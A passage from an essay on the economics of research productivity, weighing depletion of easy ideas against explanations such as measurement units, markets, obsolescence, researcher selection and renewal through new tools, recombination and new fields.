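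Jones compared fields at one point in time, measuring each field's depth by counting the earlier patents that a new patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Deeper fields had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but surprisingly, inventors started at almost the same age in every field. The average was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, but inventors in both categories started at about the same age.

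Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field. If one field required many more years of study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would face less competition. In the model, people shift between fields until the total investment in education is equal across them, and researchers in deeper fields cope by specialising. Over time, however, education and specialisation both increase. He considers this combination hard to explain without a growing burden of knowledge, because people who study longer would otherwise be expected to have broader knowledge.

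It is less clear how much of the fall in research productivity the burden of knowledge explains. If inventors start at 29 and retire at 65, starting 0.66 years later each decade shortens their careers by less than 2% per decade. If each team still produces one patent, the growth in team size lowers patents per inventor by about 1.2% a year, but research productivity in the US economy fell by about 5% a year. The burden of knowledge can account for most of that decline only if narrower training also leads researchers to have fewer or less valuable ideas. Jones assumes this effect in his model but does not measure it.

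### Evidence from mathematics and economics

Teams could also be growing because communication is cheaper, equipment is more expensive or authorship customs have changed. Mathematics needs little equipment, yet the share of its papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57% over the second half of the twentieth century.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate these explanations. The Soviet government had kept much of its mathematics from outsiders, so around 1990 mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn. The increase was large in subfields where Soviet researchers were strong, such as partial differential equations, and small in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis. Cheaper communication should have affected both sets of subfields.

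The study covers papers from 1970 to 2010 and leaves out those with Soviet authors. In subfields with a strong Soviet presence, the average number of authors rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards. In the others it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. The gap did not start to widen until shortly after 1990. After adjusting for other differences, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the new knowledge increased team size by about 8%. Mathematicians in the affected subfields also specialised more and cited more Soviet work.

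Agrawal and colleagues also find this pattern in journals local to Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians moved, so increased competition from Soviet mathematicians looking for jobs probably doesn't explain it. Their study is the best evidence that more knowledge leads to more collaboration. It also suggests that the effect is modest, because team size grew by 23% even in the subfields that the Soviet work hardly affected.

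Mathematicians also seem to be starting later. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years and found that the average age at first publication rose significantly.

The share of authors in top economics journals who were 35 or younger fell from 50.5% in 1963 to 33% in 2011, according to Daniel Hamermesh's figures, reported by Inside Higher Ed. Hamermesh found that longer doctoral programmes did not explain the change. If a growing burden of knowledge is responsible, economists must be doing the extra learning after they graduate.

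### How much the assumptions matter

The example of the 1,000 problems assumes that researchers can tell which ones are easy. Suppose instead that they can't, and spend up to 1,000 days on each problem before giving up. They still solve the easiest 300, but they also spend 700,000 days on problems they don't solve, so the total effort is about 17 times as high. If they raise the limit to 10,000 days, they solve 100 more problems, but the total effort becomes almost nine times as high again. Returns remain close to logarithmic because researchers still solve the easy problems first, even when nobody can identify them in advance. Returns also diminish in Kortum's model, where researchers have no foresight at all.

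Ignorance weakens the argument more when it keeps researchers from trying a problem at all. A forum post, *To what extent have ideas and scientific discoveries gotten harder to find?*, argues that everyone can see the easy discoveries already made, but only experts at the edge of a new field can see the ones that remain. A field could therefore look exhausted when it has many easy problems left.

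The argument also assumes a fixed stock of problems. A field that can handle anything up to 1,000 researcher-days could solve about 30 of every 100 new problems with the same spread of difficulty, without better methods. About 330 new problems per decade would therefore be enough to maintain the earlier pace of 100 solutions, even as the field used up the old problems.

The most important assumption is that draws do not improve as knowledge grows. Kortum left such improvement out to keep his model simple, but he suggested that successful research might shift the whole distribution upward. If every 10% improvement in the best technique also makes new draws 10% better, the chance of beating the best no longer falls, and research productivity stays constant, as in Romer's model. If new draws improve by only 5%, β is half what it would be with a fixed distribution.

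An advance that gives researchers better draws may also require more learning, so it can make research easier for those who understand it and harder for newcomers to enter. Benjamin Jones sees two ways research could overcome this burden. Opportunities might grow fast enough to outweigh the extra training, although he finds no sign of this in the twentieth-century productivity figures. Alternatively, a scientific revolution might replace a large body of knowledge with something simpler, or better teaching might let students absorb it faster.

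## The case that the measured decline is not depletion

Search models and the burden of knowledge explain why research productivity might fall, but the fall that Bloom and colleagues measured could have other causes. Some critics attribute the fall to the choice of units. Others argue that researchers find ideas as easily as before, but that the economy gets less growth from them. Several economists point to changes in who does research and what companies want from it.

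### Percentages or transistors

The choice of unit matters most for computer chips. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises transistor density by a fixed percentage, which gives an 18-fold fall in research productivity from 1971 to 2014. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, try assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. On that assumption, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. An exact doubling every two years would give a rise of about 165,000-fold. The growth record cannot show which assumption is right, because a steady flow of percentage improvements and an accelerating flow of fixed-size improvements produce the same curve.

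The same reversal can happen when percentage growth slows. In an invented example from Guzey and colleagues, wheat yields are 100 bushels per acre in 1970 and growing by 3% a year. Growth slows gradually to 2% by 2010, while the number of researchers stays the same. In percentage terms, research productivity falls by a third. But because yields are higher by 2010, 2% growth adds 5.4 bushels per acre a year, up from 3, so productivity measured in bushels rises by 80%.

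Guzey and colleagues also object that the units change from field to field. Bloom and colleagues switch to years of life for medicine because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. Crop yields and, since 1950, US total factor productivity have also risen in roughly a straight line, but Bloom and colleagues measure both in percentages. If economists always pick the unit in which progress looks steady, any field that hires more people will seem to have become less productive.

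The switch for medicine made a decline harder to find. Guzey and colleagues calculate that productivity in medicine rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006, but only by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. They consider this reasonable because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. Under that assumption, though, extending life gets harder even if ideas are no harder to find.

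Bloom and his co-authors replied in an appendix to the essay. They say that ideas have no natural unit, so they study exponential growth, which has raised living standards for more than a century. They argue that if a field advances linearly while its research effort grows exponentially, that strengthens their point. They also doubt that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues also call constant effort extremely unlikely.

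Measuring progress in absolute steps instead of percentages reverses the result for only one of the main cases, chips. For corn and the US economy, each unit of research effort now adds less even in absolute terms.

Guzey and colleagues also test how easily the chip result could disappear. They start with the 18-fold rise in effort and make four adjustments:

- Counting only semiconductor research, as Bloom and colleagues do in a narrower version, reduces the rise to eightfold.
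- If half of that research now concerns other devices, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is fourfold.
- If the best engineers have moved to software and the typical chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, effective effort has not risen at all.
- If older, more bureaucratic companies need twice as many people to put an idea into production, effective effort has halved.

Only the first adjustment uses data on chip research spending. The others are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as a robustness check, not as their own estimate. But the exercise shows how several moderate errors in the same direction could multiply into a large one.

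### What total factor productivity leaves out

The evidence for the US economy as a whole has a different weakness. It relies on total factor productivity, a residual that includes much besides technology and so can fall even while technology improves. In the US it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Guzey and colleagues point out that over the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. In Italy, total factor productivity was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled.

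Free products also make output statistics misleading. Encyclopaedia Britannica's sales counted towards national output. Wikipedia has more than 60 times as many articles but earns almost no revenue, so when people switched, measured output fell even though they had access to more information. Guzey and colleagues ask readers to imagine earning $200,000 a year and suggest that many would give up half of it to keep the internet. Almost none of that benefit appears in the statistics.

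These are good reasons to distrust total factor productivity over a single decade or in a single country. They are less persuasive as an explanation of the whole US decline. If research productivity had stayed constant, the 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s would have raised growth from 1.5% a year, the average for the whole period, to about 35%. If the internet had doubled everyone's real income over 30 years without appearing in the figures, true growth would have been only 2.3 percentage points a year higher. Unmeasured benefits could easily hide a recovery in growth, but not a rise to 35%. The results for crops and diseases also don't depend on total factor productivity.

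Even Romer accepts that something offsets the growth in researchers. In a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, he said that Jones was right about this and that the cause might be a short-run difficulty in speeding up research or a "fishing-out effect". Clancy's review for the OECD also finds considerable agreement on what the data show, despite intense debate. The dispute is over why productivity measured this way has fallen.

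### More patents, less growth

Research may still produce ideas, but with those ideas leading to less growth than before. Bloom and colleagues cannot test this, because they infer the number of ideas from growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use patents to stand for ideas, and measure the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth.

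The study linked US patents to Census Bureau records on nearly all private US companies with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Research spending in these data roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which reproduces the original puzzle. The study counts granted patents, citations that a patent receives from other companies in its first five years, and "breakthrough" patents. Breakthrough patents are those in the top 5% on a measure of how much a patent's text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

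Fort and colleagues test four things that "harder to find" could mean:

| Meaning of "harder to find" | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each research dollar yields fewer patents on average | Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation | Up about 1.5-fold |
| An additional research dollar yields less | Elasticity of patents to research spending within a company | Up from 0.26 to 0.48 |
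| Companies patent less, whatever they spend | Average patents in each five-year period, after adjusting for research inputs | Significant long-run decline in two of 18 versions |
| Ideas contribute less to growth | Link between growth in a company's patents and growth in its sales per worker | No weakening, and strongest in the latest years |

The elasticity is the percentage change in patents associated with a 1% change in research spending. When a company spent 10% more on research, it got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in the 2010s. Both figures imply diminishing returns within a company at any one time, since patents rise by a smaller percentage than spending. Fort and colleagues do not claim the estimates are causal, because a company might raise its research budget and its patenting for the same outside reason. They argue that this bias would have to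 grow over time to explain the rise in the elasticity.

The first result depends on which companies the data cover. Among listed companies, patents per research dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. But the share of patents that Fort and colleagues could match to listed companies fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% to 30%. Studies limited to listed companies or manufacturers therefore miss a growing part of US invention.

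If companies still find ideas and still benefit from them, the slowdown must have another cause. After adjusting for patents, company size and age, Fort and colleagues find that average growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily, ending close to its level in the late 1970s. Weaker returns to a company's own patents don't explain the fall, because a 10-point rise in the growth rate of a company's patents was associated with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker at the start of the period and 3.7 points more at the end. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas, so that an invention would still help its owner but spread less to everyone else.

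Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that the measured decline comes from markets rather than research. It cites research finding that productivity within individual companies is growing as fast as before, but less productive companies are gaining market share from more productive ones. Other research attributes the decline to lagging companies catching up with leaders more slowly. Possible reasons include market power, regulation and poor financing for promising firms. If farmers didn't buy a better seed, for example, yields would stagnate even if plant breeders were as productive as ever.

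### Can patents bear the weight?

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, since companies protect others as trade secrets. If unpatented ideas matter more for growth and have become harder to find, patent counts would miss the decline. Fort and colleagues consider this less worrying because the link between patents and growth has held steady. But that link is a correlation, and a company's sales can grow because it takes customers from a competitor, which adds little to the economy as a whole.

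A patent granted in 2015 may also represent a smaller advance than one granted in 1977. The citation and breakthrough measures partly address this, since both ended the period higher per research dollar, but breakthroughs rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell back. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the paper also found that the average patent now raises a company's share price by less than it used to. Asterisk interprets this to mean that markets reward good inventions less, but it could equally mean that investors consider the inventions less valuable.

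Fort and colleagues run 18 versions of their test, combining three measures of ideas with several measures of research input, including total payroll, a very rough stand-in for research. Two versions show significant declines, but one deserves more attention than that count suggests. It is the only conventional test to show such a decline, and it uses the most familiar combination, granted patents and ordinary research spending. Patents grew substantially more slowly than expected from that spending, and Fort and colleagues concede that this somewhat supports the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain. They find no similar shortfall for citations.

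Whether research productivity appears to fall can also depend on whether output is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose an economy starts with 1,000 patents and has 100 researchers, who add 50 patents a year. Later it has 4,500 patents and 300 researchers, who add 225 a year. Each researcher now produces 0.75 patents a year instead of 0.5, a 50% increase. But the stock of patents still grows by 5% a year, and that growth now takes three times as many researchers. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has therefore fallen to a third of its earlier level.

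In the idea production function with λ set to 1, patents per researcher rise whenever β is below 1. If patents measured ideas perfectly, the findings would therefore count strongly against the β estimate of just over 3 for the US economy, but would be compatible with the estimate of 0.2 for chips. They would show that β is zero only if the growth rate of the patent stock rose as fast as research effort. Fort and colleagues find that this growth rate did increase for the economy as a whole, with large swings, but they say their company-level estimates cannot produce a growth rate that keeps rising forever.

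Adjusting research spending for ordinary inflation instead of skilled workers' wages doesn't weaken the result. Where those wages rise faster than prices, adjusting for inflation makes measured research effort grow faster and patents per unit of effort grow more slowly than adjusting for wages would.

The market explanation fits the timing of the decline poorly, because Bloom and colleagues find research productivity falling from the 1930s, long before the changes in competition that Asterisk describes. It also cannot explain why each doubling of transistor density takes more research, because density is a technical measurement of the chip and does not depend on whether good inventions sell. Markets may account for some of the later slowdown in growth, particularly after 2000.

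### Research that replaces other research

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also find that companies get more from research than they used to. They linked research surveys to Census data on US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018. Up to 1991, a company that spent 10% more on research had plants that were about 0.1% more productive the next year. From 2008 to 2018, the difference was about 0.19%.

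The return on an additional dollar rose even more. Assuming that past research loses 15% of its commercial value each year, each extra dollar of accumulated research brought in 8.8 cents a year at first and 23.5 cents by the last period. The rise is surprising because companies should keep investing until the return falls to the cost. Ando and colleagues check whether research became more expensive, interest rates rose, companies found it harder to adjust their budgets, or a few employers gained power over researchers' pay, but none of these explains the rise.

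Some researchers conclude that research must be losing its value faster. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc, released in 1979, shows how this can happen. More than 18 competitors soon appeared, and in 1983 Lotus introduced a design that took over the market. VisiCalc lost much of its value even though its developers had not become worse at research.

To estimate the rate of obsolescence, Ando and colleagues measure how much companies reduce their own research when rivals in the same industry spend more. The estimated rate rises from about 12% a year in the first period to 32% in the last, which means that average commercial life falls from about eight years to three. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 6 and 7.5 percentage points. The return to research minus obsolescence may not have risen.

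Faster product replacement could explain why the economy grows slowly even when research laboratories are productive. A company that makes a product 10% better may win the whole market, though customers gain only the 10% improvement. If that product then stays on the market for three years instead of eight, more research goes into replacing recent products. Ando and colleagues argue that this can temporarily reduce growth even if researchers are as good at finding ideas as before.

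Changes in the estimated rate of obsolescence match only part of the research productivity record. The rate fell to 8% in the 1990s, when US research productivity briefly recovered, and rose sharply after 2000, but research productivity had already been falling for decades. The study also covers only manufacturing, and its authors concede that narrow areas, such as transistor density, can be "fished out".

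Ando and colleagues also argue that managers would have noticed if their research were becoming 8–10% less productive every year, and would have cut their budgets. This argument is weaker than it seems, because in Kortum's model companies sensibly keep spending more as research gets harder.

### Less able recruits and defensive research

Research may also look less productive because its workforce has expanded. If the people best suited to research enter first, each expansion brings in people who are less suited to it. The average researcher then produces less even if the problems are no harder. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues that this explains a substantial part of the decline.

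Ekerdt and Wu later estimated, from US data for 1960 to 2021, that the average ability of researchers had halved. Adjusting for this halves the fall in productivity, from 20-fold to tenfold, for example. Over 61 years, a halving is only about 1.1% a year, out of a total decline of about 5% a year. Bloom and colleagues' own adjustment for the ability of graduates has a similar effect.

Selection matters more for forecasts than this comparison suggests. It should stop lowering researchers' average ability once the share of workers in research levels off, so Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitory. An economist who mistakes it for depletion will estimate too high a β and predict too much of a slowdown.

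The wage adjustment that Bloom and colleagues use corrects for falling talent only if pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree. If an industry loses people like Wozniak and hires ordinary engineers at similar salaries, the loss will barely show up in its spending.

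Companies may also do research for defensive reasons. They may patent variations on an existing product to keep competitors out, or buy a new firm to stop its work. Fort and colleagues raise the possibility that very large companies have become better at excluding competitors. These companies' share of breakthrough patents fell to 59% in the 1990s but later returned to about 70%. The recovery is compatible with defensive behaviour, but large companies could also have produced more good inventions.

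Defensive research would have to make up nearly all research to explain the whole decline. If the chip industry did none in 1971 and the productivity of its other research stayed constant, about 94% of its research would have to have been defensive by 2014. For the US economy, the equivalent figure is about 98%. A smaller share could still exaggerate the decline. If half of all research became defensive, measured productivity would halve.

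These causes can operate alongside depletion. SwissCore's *Recommendations to increase research productivity* summarises a study that lists five obstacles, including market pressures that steer innovation away from social benefit, incentives that discourage risky research and the growing amount of knowledge inventors need. Castellacci and colleagues cite *The decline of research productivity?* (2026), by Arza and co-authors, for criticism of the alternatives to depletion.

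### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations are consistent with a falling ratio of growth to research effort, so more measurements of that ratio will not distinguish between them. But each explanation predicts something that depletion alone would not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of unit | Percentage gains per unit of effort fall while absolute gains rise | Fits chips, but not corn or the US economy |
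| Mismeasured growth | Physical measures show no decline | Poor fit for most crops and heart disease |
| Weaker markets | The best available technology improves as fast as before for a given research effort, but users fall further behind it | May fit the years after 2000, but not chips |
| Faster obsolescence | Each research dollar buys as large an improvement as before, but the product is replaced sooner | Fits US manufacturing after 2000, on indirect estimates |
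| Less able recruits | Researchers of equal ability are as productive as their predecessors | Explains about one percentage point of an annual decline of about five |
| Defensive research | Productivity holds up where researchers have no competitors to block | Would need to cover nearly all research to explain the whole fall |

Crop trials are a practical way to test the market explanation. If breeders' newest varieties keep improving on test plots at the old rate per researcher while farm yields lag behind, the problem is adoption. If gains per researcher also shrink on the test plots, slow adoption cannot be the cause. A similar test for obsolescence could record how much each new product improves on the last and how long it stays on sale.

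Economists could test for selection by comparing researchers with similar early records who entered the same field in different decades. Depletion should make the later entrants less productive, whereas selection alone should not. Shrinking fields offer another test, because average productivity should recover if the least able researchers leave first. Less duplication of work would have the same effect, so economists would need to track individual researchers as well as the field as a whole.

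The most direct way to test for depletion is to keep the method fixed and track the rate of discovery. Suppose a laboratory screens materials for ten years with the same instrument and procedure and equally skilled staff. If it finds fewer useful materials per hour of instrument time over that period, the remaining ones are harder to find. If the rate stays constant while the cost of each discovery rises, the laboratory should look for the cause in its wages, administration or choice of projects.

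## The case that new tools and new fields renew the supply of problems

Few laboratories keep one method for ten years, because researchers switch when a better one comes along. Some writers think this is why research as a whole need not slow down, even if every method and field is eventually exhausted. Crawford, in *It’s far too early to call “peak ideas”*, compares fields to mineral deposits, each of which runs out while people find new ones. His recent examples are computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first.

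Research productivity can stay steady only if new easy problems appear as fast as researchers solve the old ones. Historians and economists have described four main sources of such problems: new instruments, new combinations of existing ideas, new theories and new fields that branch off from old ones.

### New instruments

An instrument can give a field problems that nobody could have listed before. In 1955 Christian de Duve and his colleagues described the lysosome, a compartment in which cells break down waste, after using a centrifuge to separate the contents of cells. Biologists could then ask which diseases result when a lysosome lacks one of its enzymes. *The discovery of archaea*, a history of several discoveries in biology, cites the lysosome as an example of a discovery that depended on a particular device.

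Better versions of an old instrument can have the same effect. *What makes science successful?* lists microscopes that earned Nobel Prizes in 1925, 1953, 1986 and 2014. The 1953 prize went to Frits Zernike, whose design let biologists examine colourless, transparent material. The 2014 winners got past a supposed 0.2-micrometre limit on the resolution of optical microscopes, and biologists can now watch single molecules interact inside living cells.

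*Discovery tools* finds that 149 of the 533 discoveries that won a science Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022 were methods or tools. The ten most productive tools, including X-ray diffraction, the particle accelerator, the laser and PCR (a way of copying DNA), each led to at least four later prize-winning discoveries. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) finds that 25% of major discoveries since 1900 were made without at least one part of the standard procedure of testing hypotheses by observation and experiment.

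These counts show that tools matter, but not how often a new tool leads to many discoveries, since the top ten are on the list because they did. They also don't measure the effort that went into each discovery.

Historians have made a similar argument without statistics. Derek de Solla Price held that new instruments often come before new theories. Peter Galison's history of particle physics, *Image and Logic* (1997), describes detector builders whose traditions continued through changes in theory. According to *Role of Mathematics in Physical Sciences*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years, mostly in biology and astronomy, compared with seven driven by concepts.

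But instruments can also get harder to build. Crawford contrasts Galileo's weak telescope with the Large Hadron Collider and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, which took thousands of researchers and hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) finds that large shared facilities yield more novel and interdisciplinary work. This improves the kind of work produced, but research productivity rises only if the improvement outweighs the added cost.

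### Combinations of existing ideas

Even without a new instrument, each solved problem can become a component of something else. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models research this way, comparing it to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Another of his examples is Thomas Edison, who in the late 1870s tried thousands of materials before finding a filament that worked in his light bulb. Once the bulb existed, other inventors could combine it with other things to make a desk lamp or a headlight.

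The number of possible pairs of ideas grows much faster than the number of ideas. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 1,000 give 499,500.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas. Researchers test every new pair of ideas, 1% of pairs are useful, and each useful pair becomes a new idea. The table follows that example, with results rounded down and a cost of $1 million per test.

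| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas | Cost of testing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million | $153 trillion |

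US output in 2020 was $21 trillion, so the sixth round would take about 7% of it, but the seventh would take seven times that output. From that point, researchers already have more untested pairs than they can try, so adding more makes no difference, and progress depends on how many tests the economy can afford. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not their ability to think of them.

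Even this endless supply doesn't restore the constant research productivity of Romer's model. If 1% of tests succeed, each test adds an average of 0.01 ideas, however many already exist. When the stock of ideas doubles, the percentage growth from each test halves, so β is 1 if A counts ideas. Growth stays exponential only because a richer economy pays for more tests.

The success rate could also change. Growth can stop if complicated ideas are harder to combine than simple ones, or accelerate without limit if combining gets easier. Weitzman set out the conditions for each case but could not say which is true.

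Charles Jones assumes instead that combinations differ in quality. In an example from the essay, their productivity follows a normal distribution centred on zero. On average, it then takes two attempts to beat a technique of average quality, about six to beat one that is one standard deviation above average, and more than three million to beat one that is five standard deviations above. In Jones's model, the explosive growth in combinations just offsets this difficulty, but only if researchers can sort through them without effort and spend money only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought his mind worked rather like this, since useless combinations never occurred to him. Progress slows if every combination takes effort to examine.

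Sorting through possible combinations of ideas also gets harder as knowledge grows. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about 10^80 ways if a combination can be any size. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have modelled researchers who get worse at sorting as the number of combinations grows, and in their model progress slows but never stops.

*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) provides evidence that recombination sustains research in practice. Teng broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the chemical parts that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and only 13% introduced a new group. New groups became rarer over time, while companies found more uses for the old ones. Teng's model of the industry predicts that without recombination, growth would fall by 80% in the short run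 and eventually to zero, though this forecast depends on the model. The drugs with new groups were also more valuable, judging by citations and by how share prices responded to their patents.

### New theories

A change of theory can raise new questions about old data. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", using a shared paradigm (a set of theories, methods and model solutions) to solve puzzles they expect to have answers. Some results don't fit the paradigm, and if these anomalies become serious enough, scientists may adopt a new paradigm, which brings its own puzzles.

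In 1977 Carl Woese and George Fox compared RNA from different microbes to work out how they were related. A group of methane-producing microbes looked like bacteria, but their RNA was no closer to that of ordinary bacteria than to that of plants and animals. Biologists eventually gave these microbes, the archaea, their own main branch on the tree of life. *The Discovery of Archaea* classes this as the type of discovery Kuhn described, along with RNA splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages.

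On Kuhn's account, working through a paradigm's puzzles in detail helps to renew the supply of problems, because that is how scientists notice the anomalies that can lead to a new paradigm. The new paradigm adds problems but also makes some old questions look pointless. Revolutions on this scale are also rare. Dyson's comparison takes its seven concept-driven revolutions from Kuhn: those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, plus quantum mechanics. That is about one every 70 years across all of science, so a field running out of easy problems can't count on one arriving soon.

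Theory and instruments are also hard to separate. Woese found his anomaly with a new technique for comparing RNA. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) tried to sort Nobel Prize discoveries into Kuhn's types by recording when scientists first observed something and when they understood it. This method was too simple, because some awards combined two types of discovery and some discoveries were spread over several awards.

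### New fields

In 1962, Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science, built two models of how fields grow, which Eric Gilliam describes in the essay *When do ideas get easier to find*. In the first, explorers search an ocean with a fixed number of islands. Early finds attract more ships, the crews share tips, and the undiscovered islands run out faster and faster until people lose interest. Holton thought this described some narrow fields well. For example, a rush of work followed Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery in 1820 that an electric current produces a magnetic field. By 1873, when James Clerk Maxwell published his treatise, nobody was getting further fundamental results from that line of research, or even looking for them.

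In Holton's second model, a set of problems that looks self-contained can turn out to be part of a much larger one. Wilhelm Röntgen seemed to have worked out all the main properties of X-rays in 1895. In 1912 Max von Laue and two colleagues found that crystals diffract X-rays, which transformed the study of X-rays and of crystals. A year later Henry Moseley connected X-ray spectra to the structure of the atom. Each branch of research still runs short of problems, but many researchers, including a large share of the most original, move to the next one.

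How often new branches open then matters more than how quickly each one declines. A team might make 100 findings in its first decade in a branch, 50 in the second and 25 in the third. If a new branch opens every decade and the team moves each time, it keeps making 100 findings per decade, but if one opens only every 30 years, its average falls to about 58.

A growing workforce makes it harder for new branches to keep output per researcher constant. If each branch has room for only so many researchers, twice as many researchers need twice as many branches. US research effort has doubled about every 16 years since the 1930s, so branches would have had to open at an ever faster rate to keep up.

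Holton's best example was the particle accelerator. Each design soon reached its limits, but a new one replaced it, and accelerators as a whole improved exponentially in the mid-twentieth century. One group would spend two to five years exploiting an idea while another was already working on the next. As with Moore's law, though, steady progress doesn't show that each step took the same effort.

Gilliam thinks too few branches open today, largely because of academic incentives. Researchers who make a major change of topic are less than half as likely to write a highly cited paper as they were in the 1970s. Highly novel papers are more likely to become some of the most cited, but they can take up to 15 years to do so, long after a university has decided whether to give the author a permanent job. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) makes a similar complaint about astronomy, where reviewers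 may dismiss a search for new phenomena as "butterfly collecting".

A growing burden of knowledge would also make it harder to change topics, and Gilliam acknowledges that this explanation can't be ruled out. One of his contrasts with the past is weaker than it looks. Half the references in the leading physics journal in the early 1960s were less than three years old, which he takes as a sign of rapid branching, but a large share of the papers available to cite are recent in any fast-growing literature.

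### What long-run acceleration shows

In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, Crawford argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and the rate of progress depends on the balance. If ideas only got harder to find, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. Growth has instead accelerated over thousands of years, so he concludes that people's improvement has generally outpaced the depletion of easy ideas. He sees no reason for this to change, and regards the slower growth of the past 50 years as an aberration that depletion only partly explains.

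The acceleration of growth is hard to dispute. *Draft for comment* quotes a calculation by Romer, who assumed that income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown 2% a year for the previous thousand years. Income per person in the year 1000 would then have been a hundredth of a cent, too little to live on, so growth must once have been much slower.

Population growth could explain this without any rise in research productivity. Suppose that better technology mostly feeds more people instead of making them richer, as it did for most of history, and that each doubling of technology supports eight times the population. If the same share of people look for new ideas, with λ at 1 and β at 2, each doubling multiplies research effort by eight and cuts research productivity to a quarter, so the growth rate doubles even though ideas get harder to find. The growth rate would stay constant if β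 were 3 and fall if β were higher.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested the theory that larger populations develop technology faster. He compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and found that those with larger initial populations went on to develop technology faster. This supports the theory, although there were only a handful of regions and they differed in other ways.

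More recent evidence suggests that population alone does not explain how much a place innovates. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract from Wikipedia the time and place of innovations throughout history. For much of history, a single continent or a few countries produced more than half of them, and innovations per person vary widely even among advanced economies. Wikipedia probably covers some regions better than others, but differences this large may also have other causes, such as institutions, education and access to existing ideas.

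Recombination could also produce the acceleration. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) model people who occasionally combine or modify the goods around them. Over 200,000 years, this same process leads to a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff, which they identify with the Industrial Revolution.

Crawford's phrase "better at finding them" covers both better methods and more researchers, so long-run acceleration supports his conclusion whichever caused it. But the difference matters for the future, because the United Nations expects population growth to reach zero by the end of the century, at perhaps eleven billion people. Crawford concedes that economic growth would then fade in Charles Jones's model, but he thinks AI could remove this limit by automating research. US research effort also rose 23-fold in the past century without any acceleration in economic growth,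 which counts against the idea that better methods alone outpace depletion.

### Papers that open new questions

If renewal drives progress, work that opens new questions should matter more than work that only adds to existing ones. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, tested this on 34 million papers published between 1900 and 2020. They built a network of scientific concepts for each field and linked two concepts when a paper first dealt with both. Sometimes a new link completes a loop of concepts with no links across it, and they call the empty space inside the loop a knowledge gap.

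In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small case of the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks for a route that visits every point in a network once. Earlier papers had connected DNA computing to this problem only indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman's direct link completed a loop of connected concepts with a gap in the middle. Just over two years later, a paper on simulating Boolean circuits with DNA filled the gap by connecting two of the concepts across it.

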